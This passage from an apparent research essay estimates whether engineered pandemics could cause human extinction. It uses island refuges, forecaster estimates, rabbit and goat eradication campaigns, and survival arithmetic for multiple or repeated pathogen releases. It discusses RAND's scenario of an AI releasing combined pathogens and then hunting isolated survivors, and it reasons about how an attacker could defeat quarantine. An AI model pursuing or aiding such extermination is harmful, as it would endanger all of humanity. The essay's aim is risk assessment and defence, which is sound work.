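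A closed refuge would eventually have to open or send someone out, and the safe time to do so would depend on whether the disease persisted outside. A disease that lives only in people needs an unbroken chain of infections, which should end once too few susceptible people remain in contact. A community with its own food could outlast such a disease. If the disease had a non-human reservoir, however, the first party to leave might catch it and bring it home, no matter how many years the community had waited. COVID-19 did not test any of this, because the outside world stayed populated and kept supplying the refuges with goods and vaccines.

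Isolation was also linked to lower death rates in broader comparisons. *No Place to Hide?* cites research in which islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people during the pandemic, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. Excess deaths are deaths beyond the number expected from earlier years. In 2020–21, jurisdictions that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected, while the others had 166.5 more. A summary of that research by PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, adds that strict borders did not consistently harm economic growth.

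Part of the gap must reflect which places tried to keep the disease out. A remote island with a competent government is more likely to try, and would probably have done fairly well anyway. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere, which suggests that closing a border helps most where the sea already limits arrivals.

### Which islands might hold out

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, have tried to identify in advance which islands would make the best refuges. Their first ranking covered 20 island nations with more than 250,000 people and scored them on population, location, resources and society. According to the University of Otago, Australia came first because it produces far more food and energy than it needs. New Zealand came second and Iceland third.

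Their later study, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), combined 14 measures into a score between 0 and 1. Australia (0.71), New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58) again scored highest. Japan and Cuba came next, according to Newswise.

Trinidad and Tobago was among the ten highest-rated islands, but by January 2022 it had recorded 228 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, not far below the American figure. Even a government with the geography and resources to keep a disease out can fail to do so.

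Boyd and Wilson's ranking also leaves out small islands, because they wanted refuges from which people could rebuild a technological society. A small island might be enough for the species to survive. American Samoa had 8,000 people in 1918, which is about one-millionth of today's world population but more than the published thresholds for recovery. If one place that size kept a pandemic out, humanity could survive even if almost every other quarantine in the world failed.

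### The dispute over engineered pandemics

Natural diseases have never come close to killing everyone. Many researchers worry more about engineered pathogens, and their estimates of the danger differ enormously. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as perhaps the best source of these estimates. In the tournament, experienced forecasters and subject experts estimated the probabilities of various disasters by 2100. The groups' median estimates ranged from about 1% to 3% for a biological catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, and from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100 for human extinction from a biological cause.

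The catastrophe estimates differ by a factor of three and the extinction estimates by a factor of 500. Dividing the lower extinction figure by the lower catastrophe figure suggests that about one such catastrophe in 500 would end in extinction. The higher figures suggest about one in three. This calculation is rough, because the ratio of two medians is generally not the median of the individual ratios, but it shows that the groups held fairly similar views on whether a terrible pandemic would happen and differed much more on whether it would then kill everybody. No past pandemic can settle that second question.

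80,000 Hours urges caution about these numbers. There is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately decades ahead, and individual answers varied widely, some by several orders of magnitude. The experts already worked on catastrophic risks, and others in their fields might have given lower figures. Estimates from outside the tournament differ even more. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 3% by 2120, while a critical review of his book by Fodor put it at 0.0002%, which is 15,000 times lower.

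Ord argues that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is very probably low, because humans have already survived for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 10% per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been less than 1 in 10^91. At 0.001% per century, it would have been about 98%.

This reasoning covers only the kinds of threat that people have already lived through. 80,000 Hours argues that evolution does not select viruses for being as deadly as possible, but that a person could aim for that. On this view, it is hard to say how deadly a pandemic someone with enough skill, money and motivation might one day create.

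That is a good reason not to treat past death rates as a limit, but it mainly concerns lethality, the share of infected people who die. Some groups in the Americas may have lost as much as 98% of their people after Europeans arrived, with disease a major cause. The same loss worldwide would leave 164 million people alive. A designed pathogen might leave far fewer, but making a disease deadlier does not expose more people to it. 80,000 Hours points out that trade and air travel spread disease faster and more widely. Apart from its discussion of hypothetical mirror bacteria, which might survive in soil and dust, it does not explain how a pathogen would reach people whom no ship or aircraft visits.

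80,000 Hours refers its readers to a series of posts by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that writers on existential risk have published high estimates of biological extinction risk without strong enough evidence. His objection is mainly about the burden of proof. The lack of a known upper limit is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the probability is 3% rather than 0.0002%.

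eurydicelives, in *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, raises a practical doubt about whether AI would make biological weapons much easier to produce. The essay argues that the main obstacles are physical. Materials, equipment and time are scarce, experiments often fail for reasons no one predicted, and other people may notice what is going on. A plan with many steps can fail even when each one is fairly likely to work. Twenty steps with a 90% chance of success each would all succeed on the first attempt only about 12% of the time.

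A patient, well-funded group can repeat the steps that fail, so its eventual chance of success is not fixed at 12%, but repetition takes time and money and increases the risk of being caught. 80,000 Hours accepts much of this and notes that many past weapons programmes, including state programmes, ran into practical difficulties. A commenter on the essay replied that most of the danger would come from a future in which AI systems ran much of biological research with little human supervision. The physical obstacles would remain then, but fewer people would be in a position to notice. The essay also acknowledges that a government could already use its own laboratories without help from AI.

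If eurydicelives is right, an extremely deadly pathogen is less likely to exist. That would lower the risk of extinction, but we still wouldn't know how many people would escape such a pathogen if someone made and released it. The best evidence comes from the quarantines. Influenza eventually reached nearly every island in the South Pacific, which suggests that distance alone is poor protection. But strict quarantine kept it out of American Samoa for more than a year and out of New Caledonia for more than two, and Western Australia later protected a much larger population for nearly as long.

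A single release of a disease that spreads only between people therefore looks very unlikely to cause extinction, even if the disease is far deadlier than any in history. It would have to get past every serious attempt at isolation and also reach the people who were already cut off. This does not answer the objection raised in reply to Murphy, that whoever released the disease might go after the people it missed.

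## Eradicating rabbits and goats: what it took to reach the last animals

Nobody has ever released a deadly disease worldwide and then hunted the survivors, so the nearest evidence comes from pest control. For decades, governments and conservationists have tried to eradicate rabbits and goats in places where they ruin native vegetation, sometimes with a virus alone and sometimes with hunters who kept searching after the main killing was over. The analogy with people is poor in some respects, because people can close harbours, take medicine and work out why their neighbours are dying. But these campaigns provide real numbers on how many animals an unguided weapon misses and how much work it takes to find them.

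### Myxoma virus on the Australian mainland

Settlers brought a small group of wild rabbits from Britain to Australia in 1859, and the animals' descendants overran the continent. Proposals to use myxoma virus against them go back to 1918. In its natural host, a South American rabbit called the tapeti, the virus causes little more than a skin growth, but in European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, a lethal disease. The first field releases failed. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* reports that researchers made them in very dry country, without the mosquitoes that carry the virus between rabbits. In December 1950, after trials in wetter places, the virus began to spread from the Murray Valley in the south-east. Within five years it had reached every part of Australia where rabbits lived.

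The strain that the researchers released killed about 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, or all but one in 500. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that rabbit numbers fell by more than 90%. This was an enormous success for farmers, but it left far more rabbits than the death rate alone would suggest. If the fall was 95%, one rabbit in 20 was still alive, 25 times as many as if the original strain had infected them all. With s at 0.002, the survivor formula would then give an unexposed share of about 4.8%. The true share was probably lower, because the living rabbits also included newborns and rabbits that had caught a milder strain.

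*Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* recounts that slightly milder strains became dominant in the wild within two years, even though people were still releasing the virulent strain. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues tracked the change by collecting virus from the field over many years and testing it on laboratory rabbits of the same species. These rabbits had not lived through the epidemics, so a change in their death rate reflected a change in the virus. The milder strains still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits, but more slowly, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus from the rabbits' sores. Later strains killed between 60% and 95%.

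The rabbits also became more resistant. After each annual outbreak, researchers infected young wild-caught rabbits with the same strain, and each year a smaller share of them died. With a milder virus and more resistant rabbits, myxoma gave farmers less control over rabbit numbers than it once had.

This is the textbook case of a disease becoming milder, but the later history of the virus shows that very deadly diseases don't always do so. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes strains from the 1990s that made the immune systems of laboratory rabbits collapse, and some of them killed faster than the strain of 1950. The virus was most likely adapting to the growing resistance of wild rabbits. Selection favoured the strains that spread best, whether they were milder or harsher.

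### The haemorrhagic disease viruses

Australia used a second disease against its rabbits, rabbit haemorrhagic disease, which appeared in China in 1984 and usually kills within 12 to 36 hours of the first symptoms. *Emerging Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease Virus 2 (RHDVb), Australia* (Hall, Mahar and colleagues, 2015) gives a death rate above 90% for the classical strains of the virus. Australia released a Czech strain in 1995 and a Korean one, K5, in 2017.

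By then a different form of the virus, RHDV2, had turned up in Australia. In May 2015, during monitoring before the K5 release, scientists found it in one of three dead rabbits from the Canberra region. First seen in France in 2010, RHDV2 can partly overcome immunity to the older strains and can kill very young rabbits, which usually survive those strains. Its effect was still evident eight years after it was first detected in Australia, according to *Sustained Impact of RHDV2 on Wild Rabbit Populations across Australia*.

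Rabbits have not returned to their old numbers after every epidemic, but they are nowhere near extinction. *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release* ranks them among Australia's most important vertebrate pests, affecting 322 threatened species and costing farming more than A$200 million a year. Myxoma and the haemorrhagic viruses spread by themselves and work continuously across a continent, which explains most of their success, but *Optimising the Delivery of RHDV to Rabbits for Biocontrol* reports that they "do not achieve complete control". Landholders still poison rabbits and rip up their warrens.

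All this is fairly strong evidence that a very lethal, self-spreading disease can fail to wipe out a large, scattered population, even with later releases and a second virus. It is weaker evidence about a campaign meant to leave no survivors, because nobody tried to hunt down every rabbit that survived the viruses across Australia. People did hunt down the survivors on one small island.

### Macquarie Island

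Macquarie Island, a 128-square-kilometre part of Tasmania, lies about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica. People introduced rabbits there for food in the 1880s, and by the mid-twentieth century botanists were complaining about the damage to the vegetation. *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016) reports that poison trials in the 1950s and 60s achieved little, but that myxoma virus, which rangers used from late 1978, reduced rabbit numbers and allowed about 20 years of regrowth.

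More than two decades of infection with the virus did not eradicate the rabbits, and their numbers recovered to a peak in 2006. Some researchers blamed the removal of the island's feral cats, the last of which died in 2000. Springer disagrees, partly because rabbits had been at least as plentiful in the mid-1970s, before anyone was controlling the cats. He puts more weight on the regrown vegetation, which gave the rabbits plenty to eat, and on the virus no longer limiting their numbers. By the early 2000s, rangers could no longer obtain the virus, and blood tests showed antibodies in the surviving rabbits.

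The authorities decided to eradicate the rabbits, along with the island's rats and mice. They planned to spread poison bait over the entire island from helicopters. They expected the bait to kill more than 99% of the rabbits and planned to spend three years hunting the rest. Their first attempt, in 2010, failed because of the weather. The helicopters could not take off for three weeks, and the team went home after baiting about 8% of the island.

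It returned the following year. In February 2011, before the new baiting season, rangers released rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, mainly to protect seabirds that would otherwise have fed on large numbers of poisoned carcasses. The virus killed an estimated 80–90% of the rabbits. Helicopters then baited the whole island twice between May and June, and some areas a third time in July.

| Stage | Rabbits left, roughly |
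|---|---|
| Winter estimate before the campaign | 150,000 |
| After the virus, early 2011 | 15,000–30,000 |
| After the bait, July 2011 | about a dozen |
| After the hunt, November 2011 | none found |

The second row is approximate because it starts from the winter estimate. Hunters began work in August 2011, dividing the island into six blocks and searching each with trained dogs, traps and spotlights. Over seven months they killed only eight adult rabbits and one litter of four young. They had killed one more adult before the baiting ended. They also found traces of at least three other rabbits that they never located and assumed had died. The planners had feared that well over a hundred would survive the bait.

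Virus and bait together killed more than 99.9% of the rabbits without anyone having to find a single one, which complicates the claim that only pursuit can reach the last survivors. But the bait was not used like an ordinary fire-and-forget weapon. The pilots followed satellite-guided flight lines so that they missed no ground, and the planners chose the areas for the third drop because rabbits or rats had been common there. Such complete coverage was possible on 128 square kilometres, but mainland Australia is about 60,000 times larger. At the same funding per hectare, the operation would cost roughly A$1.5 trillion there, and the poison would also kill native animals.

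The dozen survivors still mattered because they had started to breed again. The hunters found the litter in November, about four months after the last bait drop. If the hunters had gone home in July, rabbits might well have filled the island again.

Confirming that no rabbits remained took much longer than finding the last ones. The last kill was in November 2011, but teams kept searching until March 2014. They walked more than 92,000 kilometres, over twice the Earth's circumference, and the dogs covered many times the distance their handlers did. Officials declared the eradication a success in 2014. The Tasmanian and Australian governments had committed A$24.7 million, but this also paid for removing rats and mice, so dividing it by the number of rabbits would give a misleading cost per rabbit.

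### The goats of Santiago

The Galápagos National Park and the Charles Darwin Foundation, a conservation group, set out to kill every goat on Santiago, a 585-square-kilometre island in the Galápagos, without using a virus. Sailors had left goats there centuries earlier, and the goats were stripping the vegetation that giant tortoises and other native animals depended on. *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos* (Cruz, Carrion and colleagues, 2009) reports that the team removed more than 79,000 goats in less than four and a half years, for about US$6.1 million.

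Ground hunters with dogs killed 66,213 goats, 83% of the total, and hunters in helicopters killed another 12,192, which left about 1.5%. The last 1,000 goats, 1.3% of the total, took a year and a half and cost $2.0 million, about a third of the spending. They cost an average of $2,000 each, compared with about $52 for the others. The very last ones cost more than $10,000 apiece, according to Carrion, Donlan and colleagues (2011), in *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands*. The team spent a further $467,064 to make sure that none remained.

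To find these goats, the hunters captured 213 others, fitted them with radio collars and released them. Goats are sociable, so the collared animals sought out wild ones. The hunters tracked the signals, shot the wild goats and spared the collared "Judas goat" so that it would lead them to the next group. Some Judas goats were sterilized females, nicknamed "Mata Hari" goats, that hormone treatment kept in heat for long periods. They attracted males faster than the other Judas goats did. Hughes (2012), in *Galápagos Monday*, reports that the Judas operation killed 1,174 goats between June 2004 and November 2005, about five and a half for every collared animal. When hunters searched the whole island again a year later, they found only collared goats.

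The team worked on the principle that every goat "must be treated as the last animal on the island", because one pregnant female could undo years of work. People could also undo it by reintroducing goats, as happened in 2009, when someone released six on Santiago three years after officials had declared it free of goats. Removing those six and monitoring the island cost more than $32,000. Fishermen in the Galápagos have released goats on islands for food, and some have done so to protest fishing rules.

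### Why the last animals cost the most

Search theory explains why spending per goat rose so steeply. The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed it to help the military find targets such as ships at sea, and rescue services later adopted it. U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) sets out his formula for a random search:

P = 1 − e^(−C), where C = WL/A

P is the chance of finding an object that lies in an area A. L is the distance the searcher travels, and W is the width of the strip in which the searcher notices things. C, the coverage, is the area of that strip divided by the area to be searched. When C is 1, the strip would cover the whole area once if none of it overlapped.

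The formula comes from treating the searcher's path as n pieces scattered at random over the area. Each piece has a WL/(nA) chance of passing over the object, so it misses with probability 1 − WL/(nA). The search fails only if every piece misses, which has probability (1 − WL/(nA))^n. As n grows, this approaches e^(−WL/A).

With a coverage of 1, a random search finds 63% of its targets, because it crosses some ground two or three times and leaves other ground untouched. A searcher who moves in perfectly parallel lines and misses nothing within range would find 100%. In Koopman's model, a well-run search by eye finds around 79%. The random formula is therefore a cautious estimate for an organized search, though a team that consistently looks in the wrong place can do worse.

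If searchers travel at speed V for a time T, then C equals (WV/A) × T, and WV/A has the same role as the contact rate in the earlier model of isolated groups. In both models, the same effort removes a constant fraction of those who remain, so it finds fewer targets as they become scarcer.

Suppose an island of 100 square kilometres has 10,000 goats, and hunters kill every goat within a strip 100 metres wide along their path. Each 1,000 kilometres of searching adds 1 to the coverage. With no births, the random-search formula gives these results.

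| Distance searched so far | Goats expected to remain | Distance per goat over the latest 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 3,679 | 0.16 km |
| 3,000 km | 498 | 1.2 km |
| 5,000 km | 67 | 8.6 km |
| 7,000 km | 9 | 64 km |
| 9,000 km | 1.2 | about 470 km |

The hunters do the same work in each row, but by the end they walk about 3,000 times as far for each goat as at the start. To be 95% sure that none were left, they would have to cover about 12,200 kilometres. Most of the last 3,000 kilometres would be a search for one goat or none, much like the long final stage on Macquarie.

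Santiago's costs rose less steeply than this model implies. If hunters had found its 79,579 goats by random search at a constant cost per kilometre, the last 1,000 would have taken about 70% of the money, twice their actual share. The comparison is rough because the formula ignores the time hunters spend rounding up and killing goats while they are plentiful, which made the early stages more expensive. But the Judas goats probably explain some of the difference too.

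Killing everything the searchers can see may not be enough to eradicate a population. Cacho, Hester and Spring (2007), in *Applying search theory to determine the feasibility of eradicating an invasive population*, used Koopman's formula to estimate the cost of eradicating weeds. They multiplied the chance of finding a plant by the chance that treatment would kill it, then followed the population from year to year. Seeds remain in the soil after the searchers have destroyed every visible plant, so the team has to keep coming back until the last seed has sprouted or died.

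### What feedback adds to a search

Koopman's formula assumes that the targets are motionless and equally likely to be anywhere. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute that applied the theory to hunting, points out that social animals break this assumption because they cluster. Clustering helps a random searcher little, but it made the Judas goats useful, and the hunters could exploit it without knowing where the goats were.

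Differences in terrain matter just as much. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 goats in the earlier example live on rugged ground that covers a tenth of the island. Hunters there can see goats across a strip only 10 metres wide, instead of 100. After 12,200 kilometres of random searching, the easy ground is almost certainly empty, but about 30 goats are still alive on the rugged ground. If the hunters keep searching the whole island at random, they need about 64,000 kilometres more to be 95% sure of killing them all. If they notice where the recent kills came from and search only the rugged tenth, they need about 6,400. With a method that lets them detect goats across 40 metres there, they need about 1,600.

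These savings come from recording where the search has failed and adjusting the hunt in response. On Macquarie, every hunter carried a GPS unit. The team leader downloaded the tracks each fortnight, and at monthly meetings the team looked at a map of the ground it had not yet covered. On Santiago, Cruz and colleagues used a similar mapping system to adjust and combine their hunting methods as the campaign went on.

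The same people then applied what they had learned to Isabela, an island almost eight times as large. The cost per goat fell from $81 to $65, even though goats were about a tenth as dense there as on Santiago, which search theory would lead us to expect to raise the cost. Carrion and colleagues credit the greater use of helicopters and the skills and equipment the team had already built up. In early 2005, when goats had become scarce across Isabela, the team switched from shooting them from the air to tracking more than 700 Judas goats. It then checked on these animals 5,470 times and shot 4,524 wild goats, most of them with a Judas goat. The cost comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the campaign cleared only the northern part of the island and a few goats survived in the inhabited south.

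These campaigns are also a biased sample, because conservationists choose islands where they expect to succeed and are more likely to write up successes than failures. Even so, Carrion and colleagues count more than 780 successful eradications of invasive vertebrates from islands. Persistent pursuit of the last animals clearly can work in a small place that they cannot leave.

### How far the comparison with people holds

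In most ways, people would be much harder to eradicate. They can keep a disease out, as American Samoa did in 1918, treat the sick, tell others what they have learned, and fight back. The goats on Santiago never attacked the hunters' helicopters, and the hunters could work for years without guarding their camp. Goats that survived the first hunts became "stealthier", according to Planet Forward's *Of goats and men*, but they could not study their pursuers or pass on a warning by radio. In Koopman's terms, W would not be fixed if people were the targets, because both sides would be learning and the pursuer's detection rate could fall as well as rise.

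Santiago is also an island with only about 1/250,000 of the world's land. Apart from a few fishermen who put goats back, the eradicators had no opponents able to stop them. The fishermen never defended the goats already on the island, but they forced the park to keep monitoring it for years. Human survivors would help one another with far more determination than the fishermen showed.

But rabbits breed quickly, a defence that people lack. On Macquarie the survivors had young within months. Even a fast-growing human population takes decades to double, so people would find it much harder to replace their losses. A pursuer that missed a village would also have years to correct the mistake before the village grew much larger.

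Animals that breed slowly also evolve slowly. Australian rabbits showed signs of inherited resistance to myxoma within two years, which is several rabbit generations but less than a tenth of a human one. People in a refuge could not wait for resistance to evolve. A milder virus might evolve sooner, since viruses do not depend on their host's breeding rate to evolve, but this is not certain, as recent strains of the rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus RHDV2 are still highly virulent.

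Humans would also need more survivors than rabbits to recover. Two or three rabbits might have been enough to repopulate Macquarie Island, but published estimates of the minimum for human recovery start at about a hundred people, who must be able to find one another and feed their children. A few dozen people scattered over several continents might never meet, and the species could end with them even if nothing killed them.

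The analogy is most informative about the pursuers. Park rangers, contract pilots and dog handlers carried out these campaigns on ordinary public budgets, which supports the objection that people who released a pathogen might hunt those it missed. But the rangers relied on a functioning society to resupply them and provide new hunters, and attackers who had wrecked their own supplies could not do the same. When bad weather stopped the Macquarie team in 2010, it sailed home to Hobart, renegotiated its contracts for ships, helicopters and bait, and tried again the next year. It sent fresh hunters in 2012 and 2013.

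## Several pathogens or repeated releases: the RAND scenario

Australia's successive rabbit viruses left many rabbits alive, but nobody expected the viruses to kill them all. An attacker who wanted to kill everyone might release several diseases, or keep releasing them. This would give a fire-and-forget weapon something like a pursuer's reach only if later releases killed people the first had missed.

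### What RAND concluded about pathogens

The RAND team took this possibility more seriously than nuclear war. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread it worldwide. The "key limitation", he says, is that the AI would also have to infect or kill the communities that would "inevitably isolate themselves" during a pandemic that threatened the species.

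Lethality and isolation affect different terms in the survivor formula. The team thought a combination of pathogens could push s, the share of exposed people who survive, close to zero, but it did not claim the same for u, the share of people the diseases never reach. The report, as quoted by The Sociable, therefore adds that the AI would need to take follow-up actions "to reach isolated groups and exterminate surviving human communities." The AI could spread the disease to these groups or kill them some other way.

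RAND's other reason for doubt is that a successful attack could disable the AI that launched it. RAND expects that once enough people had died, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down." The word "currently" limits the claim to systems that need people to maintain them.

According to the passages in The Sociable, the RAND team was "not able to determine" whether the scenario presents a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Vermeer's article makes a slightly stronger claim, that pandemics are a plausible extinction threat. Existential Risk Observatory, which criticized the study, says the team found extinction by this route "highly unlikely". That overstates RAND's scepticism, since the team gave no probability of extinction.

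The same critique also quotes RAND as finding it plausible that "a variety of human actors" could one day carry out an attack with a novel pathogen. If so, any extra danger from an AI, compared with a human group that wanted extinction, would have to come from what it did after the initial release. Vermeer adds that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. A laboratory accident might let one dangerous pathogen escape, but it would not be followed by a search for the people who avoided infection.

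### The arithmetic of several pathogens

Suppose an attacker releases k pathogens, each of which leaves a share s of exposed people alive. If surviving one has no bearing on surviving the next, the share who survive all of them is s multiplied by itself k times. If the same isolation blocks every pathogen, u does not change, and the survivor formula becomes:

survivors = N × [u + (1 − u)s^k]

In this example, the world population is 8.2 billion, each pathogen leaves 1% of exposed people alive (s = 0.01), and isolation protects one person in 10,000 (u = 0.0001).

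| Number of pathogens | Exposed people still alive | Isolated people still alive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81,991,800 | 820,000 | 82,811,800 |
| 2 | 819,918 | 820,000 | 1,639,918 |
| 3 | 8,199 | 820,000 | 828,199 |
| 4 | 82 | 820,000 | 820,082 |

A second pathogen kills another 81 million people, a third about 812,000 and a fourth about 8,100. That leaves only 82 exposed people in the world, too few and too scattered to count on for recovery. The number of isolated people is unchanged, and further pathogens would make almost no difference to the total.

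The second column may be too low because it assumes that everyone who is exposed has the same chance of surviving each pathogen. Some people are likely to do better against many diseases because they are young, well fed or have someone to nurse them. If one exposed person in 1,000 had an even chance of surviving each pathogen, and the average for everyone exposed stayed at 1%, more than 500,000 people would survive all four, instead of 82. The column could also be too high, because surviving one illness may leave someone too weak to survive another. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how many exposed people would live.

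### When the unexposed share would fall too

Whether u stays fixed depends on why the first pathogen missed those people. A fishing village may escape because no infected traveller happened to come that year, and another disease could easily reach it. If every escape were a matter of luck, independent from one pathogen to the next, each person's chance of surviving one pathogen would be u + (1 − u)s, or 0.010099, and the chance of surviving k of them would be that number to the power k. Two pathogens would leave about 836,000 people alive, three about 8,400 and four about 85.

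With four pathogens, the same starting figures give either 820,082 survivors or 85, depending entirely on the assumption about isolation. That assumption also determines whether the species recovers.

Unlike the lucky village, a community that admits nobody keeps out every disease that depends on travellers, including diseases it has never heard of. Most isolated populations would probably include both kinds of community. If a tenth of the 820,000 isolated people lived behind barriers that kept out every pathogen, and the rest had merely been lucky, four pathogens would leave about 82,000 alive, and further pathogens could not reduce that number.

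Measures against one disease also tend to work against others. Distancing and travel restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic cut the spread of influenza and several other infections.

Deaths from one disease can also hinder another, because people killed by the first cannot spread the second. In the earlier example of 1,000 people living near one another, a disease with an R0 of 3 left about 60 alive. A second disease that spread just as easily would have an R0 of only 0.18 among those 60 and would soon die out. As with a single disease, this protection disappears if each person's contacts do not fall as the population shrinks.

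Isolation can still fail against a series of pathogens. A barrier that stops one may not stop another. Each additional disease also makes the outside world less likely to keep working, and a community that needs fuel or medicine from outside may have to send people out when deliveries end. These are reasons to expect u to fall somewhat as k rises. But extinction would require u to fall almost to zero, so even the best-prepared communities would have to fail.

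Governments could make that less likely by always keeping some people isolated in refuges, as Snyder-Beattie and Alley propose. They call this "preemptive quarantine". They compare the refuges to a self-sustaining settlement on Mars, which many people think would substantially reduce biological risk, and argue that the same infrastructure on Earth would give almost the same protection for much less money.

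Their proposal answers a serious objection to relying on isolation, which is that a community has to learn of a pandemic in time to shut it out. People who are already in quarantine when a pandemic starts need no warning, however many pathogens are involved. After what they call a shallow investigation, Snyder-Beattie and Alley estimate that each bunker would cost roughly $100–300 million, so ten would cost $1–3 billion. By comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates American biodefence spending in 2026 at $27 billion.

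### Turchin's thirty pandemics

The best-known argument that the number of pandemics alone could be enough to cause extinction comes from the futurist Alexey Turchin, writing with Green and Denkenberger in *Artificial Multipandemic as the Most Plausible and Dangerous Global Catastrophic Risk*. They accept that a single pandemic has only a small chance of causing extinction, and write that even in the worst cases it would probably kill about half of humanity. But they argue that thirty pandemics striking together would kill everyone if each had a 0.5 chance of killing any given person and their effects combined in what the paper calls a linear way.

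The calculation is correct if "linear" means that each pandemic kills half of the people the others would have spared. Thirty such pandemics would spare about one person in 1.07 billion, or roughly eight out of 8.2 billion. Eight people scattered across the world could not rebuild the species. Twenty-seven pandemics would be enough to bring the number of survivors below a hundred.

Turchin and colleagues' argument is clever because no single disease has to be extraordinarily lethal. They get to extinction by multiplying the effects of thirty diseases. Each one would be terrible but within the range of what some communities have lived through, since past societies have recovered from pandemics that killed half their people, according to 80,000 Hours.

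But the 0.5 combines the chance that a disease reaches someone with the chance that it then kills them. If each disease reaches everyone and kills half, thirty diseases leave about eight people. If each disease reaches only half of humanity and kills everyone it reaches, the result depends on whom it misses. If all thirty miss the same half, 4.1 billion people survive. If one person in 10,000 were isolated from all of them and everyone else had an even chance of surviving each disease, about 820,008 people would survive, only eight of whom had been exposed.

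Even when isolation is imperfect, multiplying the average survival rate underestimates the number of survivors. If half of humanity had a 90% chance of surviving each pandemic, because they lived far away or took good precautions, and the other half had a 10% chance, the average would still be 50%. But after thirty pandemics about 174 million people would be left, almost all of them from the safer half. As in the earlier model of groups with different contact rates, the survivors are increasingly people with better odds.

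One way to repair Turchin's argument is to assume that isolation never works completely. Even the strict quarantines of 1918 only delayed influenza. Suppose each isolated community had an even chance of keeping out each new disease, independently of the others, and any disease that got in killed everyone there. The 820,000 isolated people would fall to about 100 after thirteen diseases, and after thirty there would almost certainly be nobody left. This version is much harder to dismiss than the original because it doesn't assume that pathogens can reach everyone at once.

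The scenario does, however, require even the most careful communities to have poor odds of keeping diseases out. If they kept out each disease 95% of the time, about 21% of them would still be uninfected after thirty diseases. Even if only a tenth of the isolated people lived in such communities, about 17,600 people would survive, several times the highest published threshold. American Samoa's quarantine worked in 1918 even though ships still called there, and a community that expected to die if it admitted anyone could be far stricter.

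An attacker might also be unable to produce so many pathogens. If four independent projects each had the roughly 12% chance of success from the earlier twenty-step example, all four would succeed only about once in 4,600 attempts. Treating the projects as independent understates the attacker's chances, because skills and equipment from one would help with the next. 80,000 Hours warns that someone who creates one pathogen may go on to create more. But more projects also require more staff and money, and create more chances for somebody to notice.

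The figure of thirty is therefore best read as an illustration of how quickly independent risks multiply. Turchin and colleagues are right that a low chance of extinction from one pandemic does not prove that several together would be equally survivable. Their argument is weaker where they treat the people who escape each pandemic as a fresh random sample of humanity.

### Repeating a release without looking

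An attacker might instead release a disease, wait for it to burn out and release it again, without finding out who was still alive. The second release would do little to people who had recovered and become immune, and it couldn't reach communities that were still isolated. Its victims would mostly be groups that had escaped the first release and since relaxed their isolation.

Such lapses would happen. Western Australia and China both eventually gave up their border policies, and a community that runs short of food or marriage partners will want to contact its neighbours. Suppose there were 820,000 isolated people at first, and each release killed the fifth of the survivors who had let their isolation lapse. About 88,000 would be left after ten releases, and it would take 41 releases to bring the number below a hundred.

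But survivors would learn from earlier releases. A village that heard over the radio that its neighbours had reopened and died would have a strong reason to stay closed. If the share caught off guard halved each time, from 20% to 10%, then 5% and so on, ten releases would leave about 534,000 people alive. An unlimited number would leave about 533,000, because hardly anyone would still be caught off guard after the first few.

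People might not learn so quickly. Some communities would have no radio, and a group that heard nothing for a generation might think the danger was a legend. People also grow tired of restrictions. But even if nobody learned, careful groups would make up a growing share of the survivors, and a blind attacker could not respond.

The closest human precedent is the series of epidemics that followed when Europeans arrived in the Americas. 80,000 Hours reports that these probably played a major part in the loss of about 80% of Mexico's native population during the sixteenth century. Four epidemics that each killed a third of those still alive would produce a loss of that size, which supports Turchin's basic point about multiplication.

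Even so, communities survived in Mexico, and people survived in the groups that suffered even heavier losses. The comparison is imperfect because nobody then understood how the diseases spread, so isolation was a much less effective defence than it would be now. Colonists were also present throughout and did harm through war and forced labour, so disease was not the only cause of the losses.

The next catastrophe could also be natural. The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, warns of "a high risk of extinction even with a viable surviving population", because a reduced humanity would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe." An attacker would then not need to reach everyone if the attack left the survivors too weak to withstand a drought, a volcanic eruption or another disease.

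The size of this risk depends on how long the survivors stay vulnerable. At 2% growth a year, 820,000 people would take about 115 years to become 8.2 million. If there were a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that could kill them all, the chance of one in that time would be about 11%. That is a serious risk, but I made up the 0.1% for illustration, and it looks high. Ord's argument from humanity's long survival suggests a lower figure, since for most of that time there were probably no more than a few million people. But those people had skills that survivors of a modern collapse might lack, so the first years after the collapse would be the most dangerous.

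### Repeating a release against known survivors

The calculation changes if the attacker finds out who is still alive and aims the next release at them. The pathogen may still be a fire-and-forget weapon, but the operation as a whole is now adaptive pursuit. The student raised this possibility in reply to Murphy.

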